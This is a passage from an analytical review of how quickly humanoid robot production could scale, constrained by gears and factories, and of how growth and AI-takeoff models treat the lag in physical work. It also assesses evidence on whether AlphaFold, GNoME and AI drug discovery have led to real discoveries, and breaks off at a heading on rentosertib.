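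The estimate for humanoids first assumes that growth slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. That looks realistic so far, since third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 a year and doubling every nine months would bring that to about 220,000 by the end of 2027. If demand surged at that point, three years of accelerated growth would raise output to 10–30 million a year.

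The top of that range is hard to believe because it requires output to grow about 5.5-fold every year for three years, faster than in any of the wartime cases, including synthetic rubber. An acceleration measured in an industry growing by 25 per cent a year may not carry over to one that is already more than doubling each year. Wartime governments could also order car factories to make tanks. But a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to its makers than any of these products, so investors might invest more than a war ministry would. Denain and Rivière do not claim to know whether the cases are optimistic or pessimistic.

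### How long factories take

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. Car assembly resembles humanoid assembly more than most manufacturing does, so Denain and Rivière estimate that building a humanoid factory in China would take at least six to nine months, even with unlimited funding. Ten to twelve months is more typical there, and most Western countries need over two years. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford re-equipped its Louisville factory for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

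The number of factories depends on how many robots fit through each one. Agility Robotics' RoboFab in the United States has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, though it currently makes 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume that such a plant could really manage 60 per cent of the target:

6,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

Car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, so it is reasonable to assume a similar rate for humanoids. At that rate, producing ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers.

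Staffing is less certain. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 to 120,000 people, based on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500, and scaling that up by floor area gives nearly 800,000. The true number is probably well below 800,000 because large plants need fewer people per robot, but even that would be a small workforce for an industry of this size.

### Why gears set the limit

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and a joint that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and they have to be precise. For any part, the most robots that existing suppliers could support is

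annual supply ÷ number needed per robot

Denain and Rivière applied this to the parts of a fairly basic humanoid without very dexterous hands.

| Type of reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for heavily loaded joints such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for tight spaces such as wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

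A robot needs all three, so the lowest figure caps production at about 500,000 a year. That is roughly 30 times the output of 2025 but only about eight times the rate of late 2026. The real cap is lower, because the calculation assumes humanoids get every reducer in the world, including those that other machines need.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like it could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each robot would need about 56 of those gears, and today's supply would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Finger gears are also much smaller than a robot's other gears, so existing production lines may not suit them. Robots without such hands can still do a lot of useful work, especially in warehouses.

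Reducers are easier to make than computer chips, since they need no clean rooms and tolerate errors a thousand times larger. Existing expansion plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible under a demand shock. New suppliers are also arriving. The German company Schaeffler plans to mass-produce strain wave gears for humanoids from 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Schaeffler has supplied more than 2 million such gears over ten years, The Robot Report notes. That averages about 200,000 a year, enough for only about 17,000 humanoids at 12 gears each, so the new lines would have to produce far more to matter.

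Torque sensors and the high-resolution encoders that measure joint positions would run short next. The present supply of each is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, so building 10 million a year would take eight times as many of both. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

All these caps are rough. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says it is "nearly impossible" to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and supply-chain data are poor. Denain and Rivière think their figures for sensors, encoders and motors are probably too low, since many manufacturers don't publish their output.

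### Three years after a breakthrough

Accounting for limits on both factories and parts gives lower estimates than the wartime cases alone. If demand surges at the end of 2027, manufacturers will spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands. Quadrupeds, which have fewer joints, could reach 8 to 15 million a year.

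These would be enormous increases, but billions of people do physical work. If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 10 million over those three years, manufacturers would build about 7.5 million robots in total, or one for every 270 manual workers, assuming there are two billion of them. Even if these robots matched human speed, which most of today's do not, and worked 20 hours a day, they would do the work of about 19 million people on eight-hour shifts, just under 1 per cent of manual workers.

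If output then doubled every year and no robots wore out, their total capacity would match two billion workers in late 2036, almost nine years after the breakthrough. The wait would be far shorter for some jobs, because buyers would put the first few million robots wherever they earned the most. Many of those jobs could be done by a pair of arms on a wheeled base, which needs fewer of the scarce gears than a humanoid because it has no hips, knees or ankles.

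Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates much faster growth, to a billion robots a year within five years. Todd argues that car manufacturers already process a similar amount of material and could convert their plants. Todd also expects mass production to make robots cheap enough to sell in such numbers. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as they did for solar energy, ten doublings would cut the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $11,000.

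The cost argument is reasonable, and prices may already be lower than Todd assumed. IDC's figures for early 2026 imply average revenue of about $30,000 per humanoid, although many of those were small models. The production estimate is much weaker because it is based on tonnes of steel and plastic, whereas robot makers would run short of components. At six planetary reducers each, a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times the current supply. If output were 10 million a year after three years, it would also have to grow tenfold in each of the next two to reach a billion a year. Denain and Rivière's range is the better basis for a forecast to 2030.

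### What happens when robots join in

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. The study's main omission is that it mostly sets aside the possibility of robots helping to build more robots. Capable humanoids could speed up construction, make components and collect training data for better models.

Using robots to replace assembly workers would not speed up production much at first, since building even 10 million humanoids a year would take relatively few workers. Robots would help more if they shortened the months it takes to build and equip a plant, or helped suppliers make more reducers and the machine tools that cut them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this feedback loop, in which robots help build more robots, could eventually become extremely fast. It would probably change the figures for 2030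 only a little, because few capable robots would exist before 2029. It could change the late-2036 date much more, since by then robots would have had years to speed up their own production.

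## How do models of growth and AI takeoff treat the lag in physical work?

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots factories could build once the software worked. Growth models cover the whole economy, including any years in which AI can do office work but machines cannot yet do most manual work. Their starting date often comes from models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to matching people at all cognitive work. AI at that level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

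### The bottleneck model

Suppose an economy has two inputs, cognitive work C and physical work P. A standard formula for its output Y is

Y = (a·C^r + (1−a)·P^r)^(1/r)

Here a is the weight of cognitive work, and r measures how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, the two inputs are perfect substitutes. If r is a large negative number, extra cognitive work is almost useless without more physical work.

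Let C and P both start at 1, with a = 0.5 and r = −1. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

As C grows, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2. If P is fixed, even unlimited cognitive work therefore only doubles output. This ceiling rises quickly as the inputs become easier to substitute for each other, and it disappears once r reaches zero.

| r | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
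|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | No limit |

When r is negative and cognitive work is plentiful, output can grow only as fast as physical work does. How fast robots arrive then determines how fast the whole economy grows.

Nobody has measured r for AI and manual work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) instead uses estimates for capital and labour in the United States, which put r between about −1.2 and −0.14. In the example above, the ceiling would then be anywhere from less than 2 to over 100.

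Physical work need not stay fixed either, because people who lose office jobs can take manual ones. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the economy into many tasks and suppose that AI does all but a share f of them almost for free. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output grows by a factor of

f^((1−r)/r)

With half the tasks left and r = −1, output rises fourfold instead of twofold, because the displaced workers move into physical work and double its supply. With a tenth of the tasks left, output rises a hundredfold.

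### How takeoff models treat robots

The best-known takeoff model covers only cognitive tasks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) as 20 per cent automation. In the median simulation, the transition took about three years, partly because AI sped up its own development.

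Davidson's model separates cognitive work from physical labour, even within a single job. For a plumber, the notes published by Open Philanthropy count looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding each movement as cognitive, but not the physical labour that requires a body. The model also assumes that only machines and equipment, not people or AI, can do a fixed share of tasks. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI without extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold, although the full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the increase at about fourfold. The model includes this physical bottleneck but does not forecast when robots will remove it.

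Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), ranks every task, from wiring a house to drafting a contract, by the compute needed to automate it. The automated share of tasks rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Once training compute passes the threshold for a task, "digital workers" can do it on ordinary chips, without anyone having to collect robot data or build a robot for it. *GATE* acknowledges that the difference between manual and cognitive work is probably important, but leaves it out for lack of good measurements. It also warns that omitting data from the model could make its timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that need a body.

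Erdil and Besiroglu consider a lag in general-purpose robotics one of the more convincing reasons why growth might not become explosive, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year. They still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. Studies of AI development seldom imply that automation would take many decades, and automating the last tasks brings the largest gains because it removes the last bottlenecks. But if those tasks are physical, much of the growth can't happen until robots can do them.

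Their calculation of how fast an AI workforce could grow also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. It implies explosive growth if

c ≤ 150,000·s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of building the equivalent of one worker and s is the share of output that the economy invests. Computing hardware alone costs about $15,000 per worker in their estimate, so investing 20 per cent of output is enough. Adding a $30,000 robot for every worker raises the required share to 43 per cent, and a $100,000 robot raises it to 83 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because many workers need no robot replacement and one robot working day and night could replace several people.

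*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical work from cognitive work. It assumes that dexterous movement needs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, far more than reasoning does, and finds that the computing cost of physical tasks could limit growth. Existing robots make the top of that range look much too high. The 552-billion-parameter system that plugged in a phone charger ran on four data-centre processors, which together perform roughly 10^16 operations a second. Scarce data is a better-supported reason for the lag than the cost of running the models.

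In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI first automates its own development and becomes superintelligent, then designs robots and directs their production in special economic zones. The same group's later AI Futures Model forecasts the automation of coding and AI research but leaves out robotics, so its dates are not forecasts of physical automation.

### Forethought's industrial explosion

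In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate once robots can build and run the factories that make more robots. Forethought expects this to start after AI has automated cognitive work, and describes three stages in what it calls a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones while an AI watches them work, gives advice and reorganises the factory around them. Forethought estimates that this could double the productivity of the average worker, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the mean. Better management could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Former office workers could double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gives a twelvefold increase, which Forethought rounds down to tenfold.

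That figure is probably too high. The best firms already employ many of the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Those firms may also have better machines, which other firms can't get through advice. And producing ten times as much takes far more materials and energy, however well people work.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and Forethought expects the first doubling of the robot stock to take about a year. It reaches that figure in two ways:

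- **From factories.** In 2022, US manufacturing produced value worth about half its physical capital, so factories that made only more factories would double in roughly two years. Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less.
- **From a single robot.** A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. Building new factories, and building them fast, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free cognitive labour from AI brings it back to about one.

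The robot estimate depends heavily on speed. The faster robots today work at a third of human speed. At that speed, a robot working three times as many hours as a person would bring in only $40,000 a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself, before allowing for new factories.

Growth then accelerates as robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. Forethought expects the robot stock to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the stock initially takes a year to double, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the doubling time would fall below a week after about six years. By then there would be roughly 260,000 times as many robots as at the start.

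The final stage involves nanotechnology, machines that build things at a very small scale. Forethought bases its speed limit on how fast animal populations grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These rates show that it is physically possible for something with a brain to reproduce quickly, but they are very weak evidence that machines able to rebuild an industrial economy could do the same.

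### An economy that builds its own workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses national accounts to study the same problem. Binder assumes that AGI can run robots and asks how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods.

The calculation uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's series, adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. If people consume nothing, output has three uses:

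x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

The list x gives each industry's output. A·x is the material used up in production, D·x is the equipment needed to replace what wears out, and g·B·x is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. Binder finds the mix of industries that maximizes g.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, where each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, and needs 80 cents of equipment in place. That leaves 40 cents for expansion, so the growth rate g is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 0.5 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.5, about 1.4 years.

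The real tables cover about 400 US industries. The next table starts with free labour and factories staffed day and night, then adds one complication at a time.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each and computing has a price | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
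| New equipment waits one month and new buildings six months before use | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots matters little because robot manufacturing is only about 1 per cent of output in the modelled economy, much less than construction, machinery or metals. Energy matters more, since a grid of solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objects that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

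These rates apply to an economy already organised for growth, unlike today's. Binder expects US electricity generation to take about four years to double from its present level and another two to double again.

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling agrees with Forethought's but does not independently confirm it. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting its factory method, and both estimates compare what factories produce with what they cost. The comparison can be used to estimate how fast machines could multiply if they needed no workers, but not when that will happen.

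### How much of the work needs hands?

Binder also estimated how much physical skill this economy would require. Binder started with the mix of industries that grows fastest, which has almost no waiters, teachers or doctors, then used a US government database to split the occupations in those industries into activities. Each activity was weighted by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of labour |
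|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | Over 50% |
| Operating a vehicle, crane or other machine | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and handling things | 33% |

About half of the last group is factory work, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. Outdoor field work, such as construction, makes up 32 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all labour, is installation, maintenance and repair.

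The breakdown depends on Binder's own judgement of which tasks need a body. It also counts tasks separately, although one person often does several at once. A technician who listens to a pump, diagnoses the fault and replaces a seal does mostly cognitive work, but someone still has to be at the pump. The shares also do not apply to the present economy, where many people clean, cook and look after others.

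Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not stop growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to that task. By the same reasoning, production could grow about 17-fold if people still had to do all installation and repair work. If robots could do none of the work in the last row, the limit would be threefold.

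Even these limits assume that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs. *GATE* has one setting in which people switch jobs freely and another in which they cannot switch at all. If nobody could switch and every task were essential, the remaining tasks would prevent any growth. AI could teach people on the job, as Forethought suggests, so free switching is probably closer to the truth, at least for simple work.

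### Does AGI bring robotics with it?

Because of the threefold limit, the most important claim in the series is Binder's claim that AGI brings robotics with it. Binder gives three main reasons. Doing every remote job would require real-time control, spatial reasoning and the ability to keep learning, which are also the skills needed to run a machine. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours. People have steered robots through skilled work for decades, which shows that the hardware is capable of such work.

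The first reason is partly true by definition. Teleoperating a robot is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate robots. But this does not show that such an AI will arrive at the same time as one that can do all office work. AI already produces original proofs of long-open problems in mathematics, while robots still often fail at ordinary chores. GPT-6 Astra's results partly support Binder. It beat specialised robot models in simulation without having been trained for the robot, but it did poorly on precision tasks.

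The comparison with a person at the controls is less convincing, because that person has spent decades handling objects. An AGI might get a similar background from video, or it might need robot data. The most important factor is how much it can learn from each hour of data. People master even the hardest manual jobs in several thousand hours of practice, far less than the half a million hours of data used to train GEN-1. An AI would probably have enough data already if it learned as efficiently as a person, but not if it still needed thousands of examples of each movement, even if it were brilliant at mathematics.

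AGI could also reduce the shortage indirectly by writing better simulators, designing robots and planning which data to collect. Davidson suggests in an online comment that AGI might soon design robots for making and distributing vaccines. Such help makes a very long delay after AGI less likely, but robots would still need physical trial and error, which would sometimes break things, and somebody would have to build the next version. A lag of a few years seems more plausible than no lag or several decades.

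### Repair, regulation and demand

Repair is the hardest part of the physical work. Faults vary, older buildings leave little room for a robot, and technicians often work by feel behind a panel, where the objection about missing touch data is strongest. Binder expects repair and the threading of loose cables to be automated last.

Binder proposes redesigning the work. Factories could build whole power rooms and ship them ready to connect, and a robot could replace a faulty module instead of repairing it in place. Aviation and data centres already do this. But the redesign would come too late for the first robot factories, which would depend on today's power stations, mines and machine tools, all designed for people to repair. Human technicians could probably do these repairs for the first few doublings.

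Outdoor work may delay growth more, because it makes up almost twice as large a share of labour and construction is the biggest industry in Binder's growing economy. Heavy machines already do much of this work, and driverless mining trucks show that closed sites can be automated early. Connecting buried pipes or guiding a hanging steel beam into place is harder to automate. Binder did not check whether an existing machine could do each construction task.

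Regulation could also slow the process. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous wealth and military power. They point out that Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the late eighteenth century, but smugglers still took machines and blueprints abroad. Binder likewise argues that some country would allow the robots. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, argues that roughly yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation.

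These are good arguments against a permanent worldwide ban, but they have little bearing on a five-year delay in one country. A robot factory is easier to stop than software because it needs land, a power connection and permits. Slow permits for each building would matter less than a late start. In Binder's tables, increasing the wait for new buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time by only about five months.

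Limited demand is a weaker objection to fast growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every year, it would reach ten times today's level in a little over three years. Growth beyond that level would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on companies and countries investing to stay ahead of each other.

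Investors will also put money in only if they expect to earn it back. In both *GATE* and Binder's model of the transition, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest, so the models leave out whether people without wages will buy companies' products. A comment accompanying the podcast episode by Moorhouse (2026) makes the broader point that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

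### Which assumption moves the date most?

Only some of these models produce a calendar date. For the others, the table lists the assumption that most affects how fast or how far output grows.

| Model | Most important assumption | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Compute needed to train AGI | Lowering the median from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moves the median date for automating cognitive work from 2043 to 2033 |
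| *GATE* | Range of compute between the first large effects and full automation | A range of eight powers of ten instead of four doubles the length of the transition, if compute grows at the same rate |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Share of tasks left for people | At r = −1, leaving a third instead of a tenth cuts the gain from a hundredfold to ninefold |
| *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model | When AI can automate AI research | Robots arrive later in the scenario if this does, while the later model gives no date for them |
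| Forethought | When robots can replace factory workers | Each year of delay postpones autonomous factories by a year |
| Binder | Whether AGI can run robots | If it cannot, output can grow only about threefold before labour runs short |

The physical lag barely affects the headline date in Davidson's model, because that date covers only cognitive work. It affects Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion much more. A ninefold rise over ten years is growth of about 25 per cent a year, just short of their threshold for explosive growth, whereas a hundredfold rise would be 58 per cent a year.

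In the Forethought and Binder models, when capable robots arrive matters far more than how much the machines cost. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive adds about seven months to each doubling in Binder's model, while a ten-year wait for capable robots delays the first doubling by ten years. Neither model estimates that wait, so using either to forecast a calendar date requires evidence about how quickly robots are becoming reliable at unfamiliar work.

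## Have scientific models led to discoveries?

Scientific discovery also depends on physical work, because laboratories have to test what models propose. Two Google DeepMind models, AlphaFold for proteins and GNoME for crystals, have been public long enough that their benchmark results can be compared with later laboratory work.

### Fifty years of data behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that measuring one protein's shape can cost around $100,000. Since the early 1970s, laboratories have published the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, most of them through the Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, measuring them all again would cost about $13 billion. DeepMind could use the structures for free, partly because journals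 have required authors to deposit them since the 1990s.

The field also had a trusted test. Every two years since 1994, the CASP contest has asked teams to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The assessors treat a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Up to 2016, the winning team's average score rarely passed 40. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

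DeepMind redesigned the model before the second jump. Extra data cannot explain the improvement, since the Protein Data Bank grows by only about 10 per cent a year. A large, clean archive made the breakthrough possible, but a forecaster who extrapolated from a data-scaling curve or from the contest's earlier scores would not have predicted it.

### What biologists did with 200 million structures

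DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and over 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found that the number of structures measured in laboratories hardly changed up to early 2024, which suggests that the predictions had not replaced laboratory work. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a researcher may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached. Even among the amino acids that AlphaFold places with very high confidence, about 10 per cent are meaningfully out of position.

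Biologists instead used AlphaFold's predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining protein structures, researchers fire X-rays at a crystallised protein and work out its structure from how the X-rays scatter. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure, which unusual proteins lacked. By early 2024, researchers reported starting from an AlphaFold prediction for over half of the unusual proteins they solved this way, compared with about 10 per cent of proteins that had a known relative.

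Some of this work has produced clear discoveries. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted that another protein, Tmem81, joined two others on the sperm to form a complex that binds to Bouncer. The team tested this prediction in the laboratory and published the result in 2024.

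To measure the wider effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Research papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. This is a good measure of where biologists turned their attention, but total research could have stayed the same. They saw no similar shift in early drug testing, though that estimate is noisy and misses the many tests that companies never publish.

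Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a larger effect on laboratory work. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more measured structures, though they published only 2.5 per cent more papers. The study was independent, but its publisher, the Innovation Growth Lab, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. The increase in structures is hard to reconcile with a nearly unchanged total unless AlphaFold's users were already becoming more productive or other researchers were submitting less. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule out the first possibility and do not claim that AlphaFold caused the increase. The evidence on medical use is also mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but researchers who used it showed no such increase across all their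 work.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

GNoME predicts whether a crystal is stable enough to exist. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, count a crystal as stable if no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. The test is whether

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best competing mixture)

is zero or less, with energies measured per atom. Researchers can calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons, but it is too slow for billions of candidates.

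The DeepMind team therefore used active learning. They began with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database that scientists had built up over a decade, according to Berkeley Lab (2023). Software generated over a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. GNoME estimated their energies, and the researchers ran DFT calculations only on the promising ones. Each calculation checked a prediction and became a new training example. After six rounds, DFT confirmed over 80 per cent of the tested candidates as stable, up from under 6 per cent at the start. GNoME's error fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

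The project produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. Only 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another, and later discoveries could rule out more.

By the time the GNoME paper came out, other researchers had independently made 736 of the 381,000 predicted crystals. This share, 0.2 per cent, is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. The chemists who made the 736 did not use GNoME's predictions, so GNoME did not lead to those discoveries. There are far fewer examples of researchers deliberately following up its predictions. Aykol (2024), of Google DeepMind, describes new chlorides that chemists made with the help of GNoME's stability estimates. *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, a 2026 paper, reports making one predicted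 magnetic compound.

### Are the crystals new, and are any useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for predicted compounds that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They picked ten entries at random from the database of stable crystals and matched every one to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but ten matches out of ten would be unlikely if fewer than about 74 per cent of all the entries matched known structures.

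Much of the problem comes from the DFT calculations, which describe a crystal at absolute zero. At that temperature, even nearly identical metals such as zirconium and hafnium can settle into separate, regular positions, but in a hot furnace they usually mix at random. Many of the predicted crystals are therefore probably ordered versions of known, disordered ones. This also weakens the DeepMind team's claim to have found 45,500 new structural patterns, because an artificially ordered crystal can count as a new pattern.

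Some entries are impractical simply because of the elements they contain. Over 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. About 23,500 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. These two groups make up about 11 per cent of the database.

*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) suggests that the materials proposed by GNoME are novel mainly in which elements they combine. Only 3.6 per cent of 5,000 public GNoME entries had a combination of elements found in crystals measured since 1980, but 77 per cent combined their elements in familiar proportions. The 5,000 were a selected subset, so they may look more novel than GNoME's entries as a whole.

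The *Chemical & Engineering News* article *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* says that critics who found duplicate crystals in the database have since called for the paper's retraction. It reports 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates, which would affect under 1 per cent of entries, so duplication is a smaller problem than disorder. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind said that it stood by all its claims and that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves call the predicted compositions credible, and DeepMind's reply is a fair answer to doubts about whether the crystals can exist, but it does not show that they are useful.

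The best case for usefulness is a list of 528 possible lithium conductors for solid batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples discussed in the paper contain elements that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. Mingda Li of MIT says in the university's article *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*, "We just need one really good material." A long list helps only if someone can find the few good entries in it.

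Newer models also have trouble with unfamiliar structures. For *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026), Zhang, Lee and colleagues made two metallic compounds with a previously unreported type of structure, then tested whether two leading generative models could predict it. Neither did in a limited number of attempts, although the structure is a stack of two known building blocks. The researchers think models could learn to combine such blocks, so this may be a gap in training rather than a permanent limit.

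### Where scaling has helped

The GNoME calculations were also used as training data for interatomic potentials. These models predict the forces between atoms, so researchers can simulate how a material behaves over time without running DFT at every step. Merchant and colleagues found that their potential improved as a power law with more data. They also tested whether it could predict if lithium or other ions would move quickly through 623 compositions it had not been trained on, and classification errors again fell as a power law. On one material absent from its training data, the potential did better than a leading model trained on hundreds of examples of that material. This is a stronger result than lower energy error alone, because ion speed matters in a real battery. However, the correct answers used in the test came from slower simulations, not measurements.

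Scale has helped much less with predicting the effects of mutations. A protein language model is trained to fill in missing amino acids, and researchers use it to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, compares these predictions with over 200 sets of laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, scores about 0.39 with 150 million parameters, 0.41 with 650 million and 0.40 with 15 billion.

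Bigger versions of ESM-2 are still better at filling in amino acids. A likely explanation for the stall is that natural sequences reflect accidents of ancestry as well as what a protein needs to work, and a larger model learns more of the accidents. Giving a model a different kind of information helps more than making it bigger. ProSST, which has only about 110 million parameters, scores about 0.51 because it also receives the protein's predicted shape.

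Weather models fall in between. Microsoft found that making its Aurora model, published in 2025, ten times larger cut its error by roughly 5 per cent. Even modest gains are valuable because people use the forecasts directly. The European weather centre began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025, and each one can be checked against the actual weather within days.

### From a molecule to a medicine

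A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Researchers first identify a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, then find a molecule that acts on the target and test it in animals. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small number of people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it against a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

The trade association BIO calculated success rates for the whole industry from 2011 to 2020. The best-known count for AI-discovered drugs, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers trials completed by the end of 2023.

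| Stage | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | 58% | Too few to count |
| Regulatory review | 91% | Too few to count |

Multiplying the rates for all drugs gives the chance that a molecule entering Phase 1 will reach patients:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

If AI-discovered drugs keep their early success rates and do as well as other drugs afterwards, about 18 per cent of the molecules that enter trials would become medicines, more than double the usual share. The Phase 1 result is encouraging, and suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence because it comes from only ten trials. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, a range that includes the usual 29 per cent. Phase 2 is also where most drugs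 fail, often because the target turns out not to matter enough in the disease.

### Rentosertib

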